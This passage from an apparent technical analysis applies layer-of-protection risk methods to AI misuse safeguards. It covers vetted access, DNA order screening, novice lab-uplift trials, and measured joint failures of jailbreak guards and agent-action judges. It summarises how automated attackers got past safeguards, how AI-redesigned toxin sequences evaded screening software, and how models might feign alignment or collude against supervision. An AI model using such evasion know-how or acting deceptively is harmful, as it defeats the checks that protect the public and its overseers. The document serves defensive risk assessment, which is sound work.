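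The remaining objection is that strict controls drive people to open-weight models, which have no accounts to check or close. Cisco Talos's logs include a person who switched to one after a refusal. The reply is that open models trail closed ones by some months, so vetting still protects the newest abilities for that long. But if a defender moves to an open model because the application took too long, the developer loses an honest customer and attackers are no worse off.

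### Credits by measure and actor

| Measure | Casual user | Persistent individual | Organised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Account and payment, alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vetted access, on the route through an exempted account | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Monitoring and bans | 1 | 1, or 2 for long campaigns with records of time to ban | 1 |

The credit for vetted access applies only to people who try to obtain an exempted account. Anyone else faces the ordinary safeguards, so an analyst can't multiply this credit by the classifiers' credit. Against casual users, a credit of 10 is defensible because an application requires documents and some waiting, and casual users by definition give up after a few attempts. A higher credit would need evidence that neither company's description of its program provides.

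Persistent individuals can wait two days, and those with clean records can pass an identity check under their real names. The people who reached Mythos Preview seem closer to this type than to an organised group. The credit could rise if testers submitted applications with false purposes and reviewers rejected them. By the usual 95 per cent bound, 29 correct rejections in a row would support a credit of 10, and each trial would take far less time than a red-team campaign. The test would cover false applications but not stolen accounts or dishonest employees at approved firms.

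Monitoring gets a credit of 1 against casual users because most of them finish before an investigator looks. Against a persistent individual whose project takes 60 days, a credit of 2 requires an average time to ban of 87 days or less, and a credit of 10 requires 26 days or less. A developer that verifies its users' identities and stores their traffic could probably meet the 87-day limit. To show this, the developer would need testers to run similar projects without warning the investigators, and a record of how long each account lasted.

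An organised group can use several people's genuine identities and several companies' models, and it can keep the answers from every account it loses. Against such a group, the credit for all four measures stays at 1.

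## Obstacles outside the AI system

A person who gets a harmful answer from a model still has to act on it. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill, equipment and materials, and often DNA that a supplier has agreed to make. Breaking into a computer network requires finding a weakness that nobody has fixed and using it before the defenders respond. These obstacles remain whichever model the person used.

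### Safeguards and circumstances

LOPA can't credit all of these obstacles in the same way, because only some of them respond to an attack.

| Obstacle | Detect | Decide | Act | Place in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Sequences that resemble a known hazard | Software, then staff | Refuse to make the DNA | Protection layer |
| Network monitoring | Signs of an intruder | Automatic rules or staff | Isolate the affected machines | Protection layer |
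| Patched software | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing during the attack | Enabling condition: the attack needs an unpatched system |
| Lack of skill | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Conditional modifier |
| Lack of materials | Nothing, unless a seller checks | Nothing, unless a seller checks | Nothing, unless a seller checks | Conditional modifier |

A tester can send a DNA supplier a suspicious order to see whether the company refuses it, but nobody can run a proof test on an attacker's inexperience. Inexperience is a circumstance, so at most it enters the calculation as a conditional modifier, like the quietness of the industrial estate beside the Buncefield depot.

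An attacker's lack of skill also doesn't easily meet two of HSE's conditions for a modifier. It isn't independent of the AI system, because a model can teach the skill, and it is hard to audit, because the analyst doesn't know who the attacker is.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Biologists often order custom-made DNA online. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs one of the suppliers, describes how a company screens these orders. It compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A refusal at this stage comes before the dangerous material exists, unlike a ban that follows weeks of misuse.

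American companies began screening nucleic acid orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 and to software that private firms developed in the mid-2000s. Many of today's suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win customers from one that doesn't.

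An analyst needs to know how much of the market screens, and how well. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit organisation that works on biosecurity. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose the industry just meets both targets, and the 90 per cent refers to the suppliers that screen. A buyer who picks a supplier at random then gets a dangerous order through with probability

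0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28,

a credit of 3.6. A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen faces a PFD of 1. For that reason Sentinel Bio has a further target, that policies and disclosures should leave a malicious buyer unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This makes auditing awkward, since the public can't see the results that would justify the credit.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

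The United States issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order above a minimum length with NIST-verified software, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratories can also make DNA themselves on benchtop machines, so the policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised.

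Two provisions are directly relevant to LOPA's auditability test. NIST will run its own simulated attacks on screening software and suppliers, whereas the previous framework relied on what companies reported about themselves. A laboratory that breaches the requirements can lose its funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, so at the end of 2026 an analyst can credit hardly any of this. It also leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science* magazine's coverage, quotes American biosecurity specialists who raise further doubts. Drew Endy of Stanford University pointed out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines,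 although many are already in use.

A Senate bill would extend the duty to all gene synthesis providers by directing the Secretary of Commerce to require them to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with a House bill and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027.

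Europe is further behind, and neither the EU nor Britain appears to have had a binding screening law in force by late 2026. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with new biosecurity safeguards in December 2025, but Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reported in mid-2026 that Parliament and Council had not yet begun formal scrutiny of it. Britain's government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists the EU proposal and the British guidance among parallel efforts abroad and suggests that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American laboratories.

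### Sequences redesigned by AI

Screening software that looks for known sequences may miss a different sequence with the same function. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and two colleagues tested this before a workshop in October 2023. They used AI to write alternative versions of the gene for a toxin and sent them to four DNA synthesis companies. The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that virtually all the sequences passed screening.

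Two years later, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the full study in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and found that existing screening software did not catch them reliably. They then worked with the companies on an update. In a second trial, according to GlobalSpec, the updated tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences.

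For a single order of this kind, the software's credit therefore rose from roughly 1 to 33. The second figure, like Anthropic's 99 per cent for the Amazon bypass, measures a fix against an attack its developers already knew, and it applies only to suppliers that installed the update. Nobody made the proteins, so some of the sequences that got through might have been harmless. The test covered only the software. A real order also has to get past the customer check, but a flag from the software normally triggers that check, so the two count as one layer.

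The consequences of a refusal could matter as much as the miss rate. Under the new American policy, verified screeners report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. If each order gets through with probability 0.03 and half of the refusals lead to an investigation that ends the campaign, the formula for bans puts the buyer's chance of eventually succeeding at 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.5), or about 6 per cent, a credit of 17. Replacing a closed chatbot account is much easier than escaping an investigation. The one-half is invented, though, and nobody can measure the real figure until the reporting system has run for some time.

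### A trial of novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much of the missing laboratory skill a model can supply, which hardly anyone had measured before. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet but no AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Both groups received training only in safety. The participants worked on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one as a stand-in.

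Only 4 of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even a reduction in success. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, which came from an analysis they had specified in advance.

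Hong and colleagues planned the trial for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates that actually occurred, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it can't show that the models made no difference. It does show that the chatbots of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks.

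The 5.2 per cent figure could be too high or too low for a real attempt. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and let participants do the tasks separately rather than as one project. But participants could not study at home, whereas a persistent individual could practise for a year.

### What the trial says about 2026 models

Models from 2025 made mistakes that later ones avoid. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records for one task. The task began with a choice of materials, which required a computer but no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone on to use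 the right materials with the right method. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate for the manual part is 21 per cent if measured against the 56 and 41 per cent if measured against the 29.

The models had often given wrong advice on the choice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. So part of the apparent lack of skill was a lack of good advice, which newer models can supply. The 41 per cent is an upper estimate, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 17 still failed.

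Other evidence on recent models is mixed. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that three dozen experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of a SecureBio test of virology troubleshooting, while novices with AI help scored 28 per cent and the latest models on their own scored 55 to 61 per cent. The gap between the last two figures suggests that novices get much less out of a model than it can provide. Choosing what to do next in a real project also remains hard for the models themselves. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a preprint from the start-up Gamow Labs, tested agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria.

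No published trial appears to have tested novices in a laboratory with access to 2026 models. Until one does, an analyst can't apply the 5.2 per cent figure to those models, just as they can't apply one model's refusal rate to its successor.

### Skill that people can learn or buy

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity experts rely too much on novices' lack of practice as a barrier. They separate basic techniques, which people can learn in weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. They regard only this judgement as a serious barrier, and they don't think every dangerous project requires it. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without AI completed the cell culture task, which experts had expected to be difficult, but very few completed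 the whole sequence.

An analyst who uses skill as a modifier must specify the skill and whom the modifier applies to. An organised group can recruit someone who already has the skill, so the modifier for that group is 1.

Companies also sell laboratory work as a service. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a laboratory launched by Ginkgo Bioworks in March 2026, where a customer submits a protocol in plain language and automated equipment carries it out. The customer needs less skill, but a business handles the request and can check who is asking and why. Like DNA screening, such a check would be a layer an auditor can test. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on safeguards for automated laboratories and contract research firms, which suggests the checks are still immature.

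Similarly, a seller's checks on customers who buy materials may earn credit as a protection layer, but where sellers make no such checks, scarcity alone does not count as a safeguard. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes American interceptions of biological material as mostly luck, by agents who have no standard protocol for identifying what they seize. By that account, border inspection fails the effectiveness test because it depends on an agent happening to look.

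### Patches and defenders

In a cyber attack, the obstacles outside the AI system are the target's defenses. Software makers release patches for known flaws, and the target's staff install them. Once a system is patched, an attack on that flaw fails without anyone having to respond. The analyst can treat exposure to a known flaw as an enabling condition, measured as the fraction of the year in which the system is open to it.

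Suppose a company learns of four serious flaws a year and takes 30 days to install each patch, while attackers need 25 days to turn a published flaw into a working attack. The company is exposed for 4 × 5 = 20 days a year, or 5.5 per cent of the time. If an AI model cuts the attackers' 25 days to one, the exposure rises to 116 days, or 32 per cent. Patching then reduces risk by a factor of only 3, down from 18, even though the company's staff work just as they did before. Patching protects even less against attackers who wait for a gap, and not at all against flaws that only the attacker knows about.

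Monitoring counts as a protection layer if the defenders can isolate the affected machines before the intruder finishes. If they need four hours and the intruder needs ten, the layer can work. If an AI model cuts the intruder's time to two hours, the PFD is 1 even when every alert sounds. Under Bridges and colleagues' rule, a small security team that handles all the alerts counts as one layer, however many monitoring products the company has bought.

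A developer's safeguards can also hinder defenders, as happened when a hosted model's refusal slowed the response to the Hugging Face break-in. Tighter classifiers may lower the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of the developer's own layer but raise that of the defenders' layer behind it.

### Whether they hold when the AI's safeguards fail

An outside obstacle matters most when the earlier layers have failed, and in that case the person has a capable model to help. The obstacle's PFD must therefore be estimated for people who have that help. Suppose a novice completes some harmful project with probability 0.05 alone and 0.25 with a model's full help, and the developer's layers have a PFD of 0.1. An analyst who measured novices without AI would calculate 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but the correct product is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, five times higher.

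The people whom the developer stops may carry on without the model. That adds 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, for a total of 0.07. Without safeguards the total would be 0.25, so the developer's layers cut it by a factor of 3.6, rather than the 10 that their PFD implies. Perfect safeguards would cut it by a factor of 5, because the 0.05 from people working without the model would remain. The help that a model gives therefore limits how much its safeguards can reduce the total harm. If the novice trial's estimate of 1.4 held for a whole project, even perfect safeguards would cut the total by only a factor of 1.4. These figures leave out people who would not have tried without AI, whose number is unknown.

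AI can also weaken DNA screening. Monrad and colleagues report that the abilities of AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. The redesigned sequences in the *Science* study came from protein design tools, so a chatbot's refusals would not have prevented them. Someone using such tools would have met almost no obstacle if the screening software lacked the update, while an order for the toxin's original sequence might have triggered an alarm. A supplier's customer check and an AI developer's vetting can also fail together, since a dishonest employee of a respected laboratory would probably pass both.

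Layers outside the AI system share less with it than the layers inside it do. A jailbreak changes what a model will write, but a DNA supplier's software doesn't receive the prompt. The supplier has its own database, staff and legal duties, and its check covers a buyer who got the design from a colleague or a textbook. The check also works when the model has no safeguards, which matters because outside obstacles are the only ones left for a person with an open-weight model. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small, informal comparison in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused a harmless question about preparing clinical samples, while the open-weight models all answered it, two of them better than Opus 5.

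The dependence on AI therefore justifies giving these layers less credit, but not ignoring them. It also affects some more than others. A supplier can update its software and install the new version everywhere, as the companies in the *Science* study did, but nobody can take back a skill that a model has given an attacker.

### Credit, and who can claim it

| Obstacle | Reduction defensible at the end of 2026 | What it could reach | Who would have to audit it |
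|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening, market as a whole | 1 | About 3 against casual users and persistent individuals | NIST, and a similar body in each country |
| DNA screening, if every supplier had to screen | Doesn't yet apply | 10 against the same actors | The same bodies |
| Patched software | 1 for an unspecified target | Whatever the target's own records support | The target's owner |
| Network monitoring | 1 for an unspecified target | 10 for a network whose defenders pass surprise tests | The target's owner and outside testers |
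| Lack of skill (modifier) | 1 | Up to 10 against novices | Researchers who repeat the trial with each generation of models |
| Lack of materials (modifier) | 1 | 1, unless sellers check buyers | Sellers and customs authorities |

DNA screening gets credits of 1 more because evidence is missing than because screening is judged to fail. Nobody has published a measured detection rate for the whole market, and NIST has not yet tested the suppliers. Once it has, the share of suppliers that don't screen will limit the credit, so requiring every supplier to screen would help more than better software. Against an organised group, the credit stays at 1 in both rows because its members may have a legitimate laboratory's credentials.

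A skill modifier of 1 almost certainly overstates the risk, since most people could not carry out a biological attack even with a good model. But the available estimate is for models that developers have since replaced. An analyst who starts from trials of how much a model helps novices, then multiplies by a skill modifier, would also count the novices' lack of skill twice.

For cyber attacks, credit for human defenders applies only to a specific target. The operator of a particular power grid can test its own defenders and use the result. An AI developer whose scenario is an attack on any company has to assume that the attacker will look for a badly defended one.

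A developer can't put these credits into its own case because they fail the auditability test. The developer doesn't choose the DNA suppliers' software, see their test results or hear when one of them stops screening. A tank operator would be in the same position if it claimed credit for a trip on a neighbour's site without access to the maintenance records. A developer could partly solve this with contracts and shared test data, at least with the larger suppliers, but it can't make an agreement with every company an attacker might target.

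Another difficulty arises when several developers claim credit for the same layer. Suppose five developers each need to reduce risk by a factor of 100, and each counts on DNA screening for a factor of 10 and on its own safeguards for another factor of 10. If screening provides no reduction, all five miss their targets by a factor of 10 at once. A government that sets a target for the whole country can count screening once and decide how much protection the developers must still provide. Until a government does this, each developer has to meet its target with the layers it runs itself.

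## Measuring whether AI safeguards fail together

A developer can multiply the credits of its layers only if those layers fail independently. Layers that work differently can still fail against the same attacks, so it isn't enough to argue, as is usual, that one layer reads the prompt, another reads the answer and another watches the account. Two papers from 2026 measured how often such layers fail together, one for safeguards around a chat model and the other for checks on what AI agents do.

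### From a correlation to a credit

Suppose that two layers with PFDs p₁ and p₂ face the same demand. The correlation φ is 0 if they fail independently, and positive if a failure of one makes a failure of the other more likely. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that both fail as

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the product that LOPA uses, and the second is the error in that product. If both PFDs are 0.1, the square root is 0.09, so a φ of 0.3 adds 0.027 to the 0.01 that independence would give.

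| φ | Both fail, PFDs of 0.1 | Credit | Both fail, PFDs of 0.01 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 53 | 0.11% | 920 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 27 | 0.31% | 330 |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 13 | 0.75% | 130 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 1% | 100 |

Correlation reduces the credit of reliable layers more than that of mediocre ones. For two layers with equal PFDs, a φ of 0.3 cuts a claimed combined credit of 100 by a factor of almost 4, and one of 10,000 by a factor of about 30. The second layer cannot contribute a credit of more than 1/φ, which is 3.3 at a φ of 0.3, however reliable the layers are.

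A φ of 0.3 can also mean total overlap. If one layer has a PFD of 0.01 and the other 0.1, φ can't exceed 0.30, and at that value everything that gets past the better layer also gets past the other. An analyst therefore needs the two failure rates as well as φ.

Reliability engineers usually describe shared failures with the beta factor. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) defines it as the chance that, when one channel fails, a common cause disables the others too. In the earlier example of two alarms that share a controller, β was 0.2, and the pair's PFD of 0.026 corresponds to a φ of 0.18. The two numbers are nearly equal for rare failures. But φ measures joint failures without attributing them to a common cause, so it is easier to use than β for AI safeguards, whose shared causes nobody can list.

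### Seven safeguards on one open model

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model with weak refusal training:

- a separate classifier, which they call the guard model
- two probes that read the main model's activity at different depths
- two filters that look for unusual text
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a wrapper that runs several altered copies of a request and follows the majority result

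Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated attacker that tried to get help with 100 harmful requests and adapted to each safeguard in turn. They ran every search three times.

The attacker succeeded on 74 per cent of requests against the unprotected model. The guard model cut this to 3 per cent and the wrapper to 65 per cent. With any of the other five safeguards, the rate stayed between 72 and 75 per cent, indistinguishable from the unprotected rate.

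The guard model let so few attacks through that its failures could hardly coincide with those of the other six safeguards. Those six form fifteen pairs, and the correlations between their failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations could reflect the attack's tendency to succeed on the same requests each time, rather than weaknesses that the safeguards share. When Alotaibi and Ahmed compared separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model, the runs succeeded on much the same requests, with an average φ of 0.62. Only five of the fifteen pairs exceeded that baseline, by at most 0.026, which is less than the variation of up to 0.094 among the three estimates of the baseline.

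An earlier version of the paper reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75, all statistically significant, from a single run of each search. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that some of those searches shared a stream of random numbers, so two safeguards that had no effect could produce the same search twice. The older range still appears in other work, including Yang's.

Most of the correlation arose because some harmful requests are more likely than others to be answered. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often the unprotected model answered each request, the average correlation fell by 71 per cent, from 0.585 to 0.171. The same adjustment reduced the correlation by only 34 per cent on Llama-2, which refuses much more readily.

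They also sent the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard. One filter and one probe blocked none of them, so both passed on the unprotected model's answers. That is why the pair had a φ of 1.000, which would normally mean that they always fail together. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800.

### What the assembled stack did

LOPA requires the failure rate of all the layers together, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured it by attacking the assembled system. They left the guard model out of one test because it blocked nearly everything. In that test, the other six safeguards together let through 57 per cent of the requests, which gives them a credit of 1.7.

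Multiplying the six separate failure rates gives a predicted combined failure rate of 14 per cent, a credit of 7. This is too low, partly because each rate already includes the main model's own refusals, so multiplying counts them six times. A more careful estimate is the share of requests that got past all six safeguards when the attacker faced each one separately. That share was 47 per cent, which was still too low.

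The combined system also refused more harmless prompts than expected from testing each safeguard separately. The seven safeguards together refused 83 per cent of a set of harmless prompts, although only 60 per cent were refused by at least one safeguard on its own. The model without safeguards refused 8 per cent.

A different automated attacker changed the ranking. It made about a thirtieth as many attempts and succeeded against the unprotected model only 22 per cent of the time, but it got past the guard model 19 per cent of the time. The guard model thus cut the first attacker's success by a factor of about 25 and the second's by about 1.1. These ratios are rough because the attackers got more search time against protected models, but a credit based on the first attacker alone would have been far too high for the second. The fifteen correlations again did not stand out from the baseline.

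Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the method works only when safeguards fail fairly often. On Llama-2, the attacker succeeded on about 15 of the 100 requests, and the three estimates of the baseline correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too unstable to use for comparison. The need for frequent failures is a problem for LOPA because the layers that deserve credit rarely fail.

### Fixed rules and AI judges

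AI agents can do damage directly, for instance by deleting a company's database. Yang studied separate checks that approve or block an agent's actions before it takes them. Yang compared a layer of 174 fixed rules, which match patterns in the text of an action, with four AI judges (three Claude models and one from OpenAI). The test used 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked.

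| Pair | Missed separately | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured | Combined credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 19 |
| Fixed rules and one Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 80 |

Adding a second judge halved the misses, while adding the rules cut them by a factor of 8. The formula above gives a φ of 0.43 for the two judges.

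Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent independent layers. If a pair misses a fraction P together, and g is the geometric mean of the two separate miss rates, the number is

n = ln P / ln g.

For the two judges, this ratio is ln(29/560) / ln(59/560) = 1.32, so the pair is equivalent to about one and a third independent layers. The ratio for the rules and the judge is 2.06, compared with 2 for independent layers. Under a stricter count that treats actions sent to a human for review as missed, all four judges together are equivalent to only 1.65 independent layers.

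The number of equivalent layers can be misleading when one layer is much weaker than the other. Yang also tried a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 86 per cent of the dangerous actions. Pairing this list with a judge would give at least 1.83 equivalent layers even if the list caught nothing that the judge missed. A high number is therefore not very informative unless both layers are reasonably good.

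Using judges from different companies didn't restore independence. A judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and one from OpenAI together amounted to 1.26 layers under the stricter count. As with the probes that Cunningham and colleagues tested, what a layer reads and how it decides seem to matter more than who made it.

The result for the rules is encouraging but limited. The actions came from the same project as the rules, and developers had used two of the three sets to tune or patch the rules. On the third set, which covered cloud services and similar subjects, the rules missed 53 per cent. On risky code collected by another team, the rules and judges fell about midway between independence and total overlap. Because the planned test for independence failed, Yang concludes only that the test detected no correlation between the rules and the judges.

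The study's largest gap for misuse is that nobody was trying to get past the checks. Yang points out that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Against such an attacker, the rules have a PFD near 1, and the rules and judge together protect no better than the judge alone.

### Shared construction or shared hard cases

Layers can fail together because they were built in similar ways, for example by training on the same data. Some cases are also hard for any layer, which makes failures correlated even between layers that have nothing in common.

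Suppose that 90 per cent of attacks are easy to recognise and two layers each miss 5 per cent of them. The other 10 per cent are hard, and each layer misses 55 per cent. Each layer's overall PFD is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.1. If the layers fail independently within each kind of attack, both fail with probability

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325,

a credit of 31 instead of 100, and a φ of 0.25.

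Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical programs reliable by having separate teams write several versions, assuming the versions would fail on different inputs. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes how Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 with 27 independently written programs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had already shown mathematically that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to cause this. Ghanem also attributes the result partly to the programmers, since people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Even in that experiment, it is hard to separate the effect of how the programs were written from the effect of input difficulty.

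The two 2026 papers cannot separate them either. Every safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test surrounds the same main model, and the same automated grader judged every answer. They say that separating them would require changing the main model while keeping the safeguards fixed. When they switched to Llama-2, they also retrained the probes, and the attacker succeeded much less often, so that comparison does not quite meet the requirement.

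Yang's difficulty score for each action is the fraction of the other layers that missed it. The score accounts for between 32 and 62 per cent of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on which layers contribute to it and how the study counts actions sent for human review. The score is also ambiguous, because actions in a blind spot shared by all the judges will look hard. Yang tested one possible shared weakness directly, using actions written in a disguised form. Pairs of judges missed these together less often than other dangerous actions, but there were too few joint misses to rule out a weak effect.

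The cause of joint failures affects the remedy but not the credit, which depends only on how often both layers fail. A developer can fix a shared blind spot by building one layer differently, but can reduce shared difficulty only with a layer for which those cases are easier, such as an identity check that ignores the text. An analyst can also account for some of the shared difficulty by analysing separate scenarios. If the hard attacks in the example came only from organised groups, the two layers would have a combined credit of 3.3 against those groups and 400 against everyone else.

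### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, used argument instead of experiment to examine weaknesses that safety techniques share. They asked which of seven conditions would defeat each of seven techniques for making a model's own behaviour safe. One condition is that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and another is that its good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

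Training on human feedback, training on another model's feedback, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one all take few resources to add to current models, but they share nearly all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai judge that five of the seven conditions would defeat all three techniques, and that collusion between AI systems would also defeat the two that rely on AI supervision. Since refusal training normally uses feedback from people, models or both, a developer that uses both kinds of feedback shouldn't count them as two layers of protection.

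Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, which might expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering alters the internal activity linked to particular concepts, and should still work under most of the other conditions. Of the seven conditions, only training that generalises badly clearly makes both techniques fail. However, when Dung and Mai wrote, nobody had shown debate working in a leading general-purpose model.

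Dung and Mai show why independence matters with an example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together in one case in ten billion, but if the failures always coincide, they do so in one case in ten. They call their analysis exploratory, and it concerns models that misbehave on their own more than people who misuse them. It helps an analyst identify layers that probably belong together, but it gives no value for φ.

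### Merge the layers or leave LOPA

An analyst who doesn't know φ can still set a safe credit. Two layers can't fail together more often than the better one fails, so the pair deserves at least the better layer's credit, provided that this layer's PFD is right for the attacker in question and the other layer doesn't interfere with it. The analyst can therefore count the two as one layer with that credit, as HSE already does for layers that share a sensor, operator or valve. For AI safeguards, the analyst should merge any layers that were trained on similar data, process the same text or depend on the same model, unless a test has measured how often they fail together.

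Merging two safeguards into one layer understates their protection. At PFDs of 0.1 and a φ of 0.3, merging gives a credit of 10 when the true figure is 27. Multiplying gives 100, which is further off and overstates the protection. At the same PFDs, multiplying is closer to the truth when φ is below about 0.24, but it still understates the risk. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest that merging is often nearly exact. They attacked four pairs of safeguards as assembled systems, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. Against one pair, the attacker's success rate was 72.3 per cent, compared with 72.0 per cent against the better safeguard in it.

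A developer that wants credit for both layers has to use an event tree instead of LOPA's multiplication. Each branch needs the conditional probability that a layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. In Yang's counts, the second judge misses 10.5 per cent of all dangerous actions but 49 per cent of those that the first judge missed, so the tree gives a probability of 0.105 × 0.49, or about 0.05, that both miss. For the rules and the judge, the conditional miss rate is about 9 per cent, close to the judge's overall rate.

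Measuring the conditional probability that the second layer fails when the first has failed takes a lot of testing. To support a credit of 10 for the second layer by the usual 95 per cent bound, testers must see it stop 29 campaigns in a row that have already got past the first. If the first layer fails in a tenth of campaigns, they need about 290 campaigns to find those 29. Switching off the first layer would save time, but testers would then learn how often the second layer fails in general, not how often it fails against people able to beat the first.

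Testers also have to attack the layers together, because an attacker who faces both will look for a way past both at once. The simplest approach is often to test the whole group of layers and give it one credit, as Clymer and colleagues do. Sharma and colleagues' replayed prompts provide something close to the figures an event tree needs, but only for single attempts.

### A correlated layer still helps

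Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer reduces the risk whenever it stops anything the first one lets through, so the weaker layer can be useful even when the analysis merges the two. The reduction is p₁(1 − c), where c is the chance that the second layer fails when the first has failed. With two PFDs of 0.1 and a φ of 0.3, c is 0.37, so the second layer prevents 63 per cent of the failures that the first lets through. Yang's second judge prevented about half of the remaining failures. A developer can have good reason to run such a layer without claiming credit for it, just as a plant keeps fire hoses that LOPA leaves out.

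Some correlated layers add little or nothing, however. Yang added rules for cloud services to the fixed rules, which cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent under the stricter count. But the new rules caught no action that any group of three judges had missed. A developer that reported only the rules' lower miss rate would have given the false impression that the whole system had become safer. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, all seven safeguards together stopped hardly any more attacks than the guard model alone.

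## Testing, change control and outside audit

Credit for a protection layer assumes that the layer is tested, so it no longer holds when testing stops. Bridges and Casarez (2020, in *LOPA in Action*) give a worksheet for a drum that would burst if hot liquid flowed back into it. The pipe has two check valves, which let liquid through in only one direction, but the analyst gave them no credit because nobody at the plant inspected or tested them.

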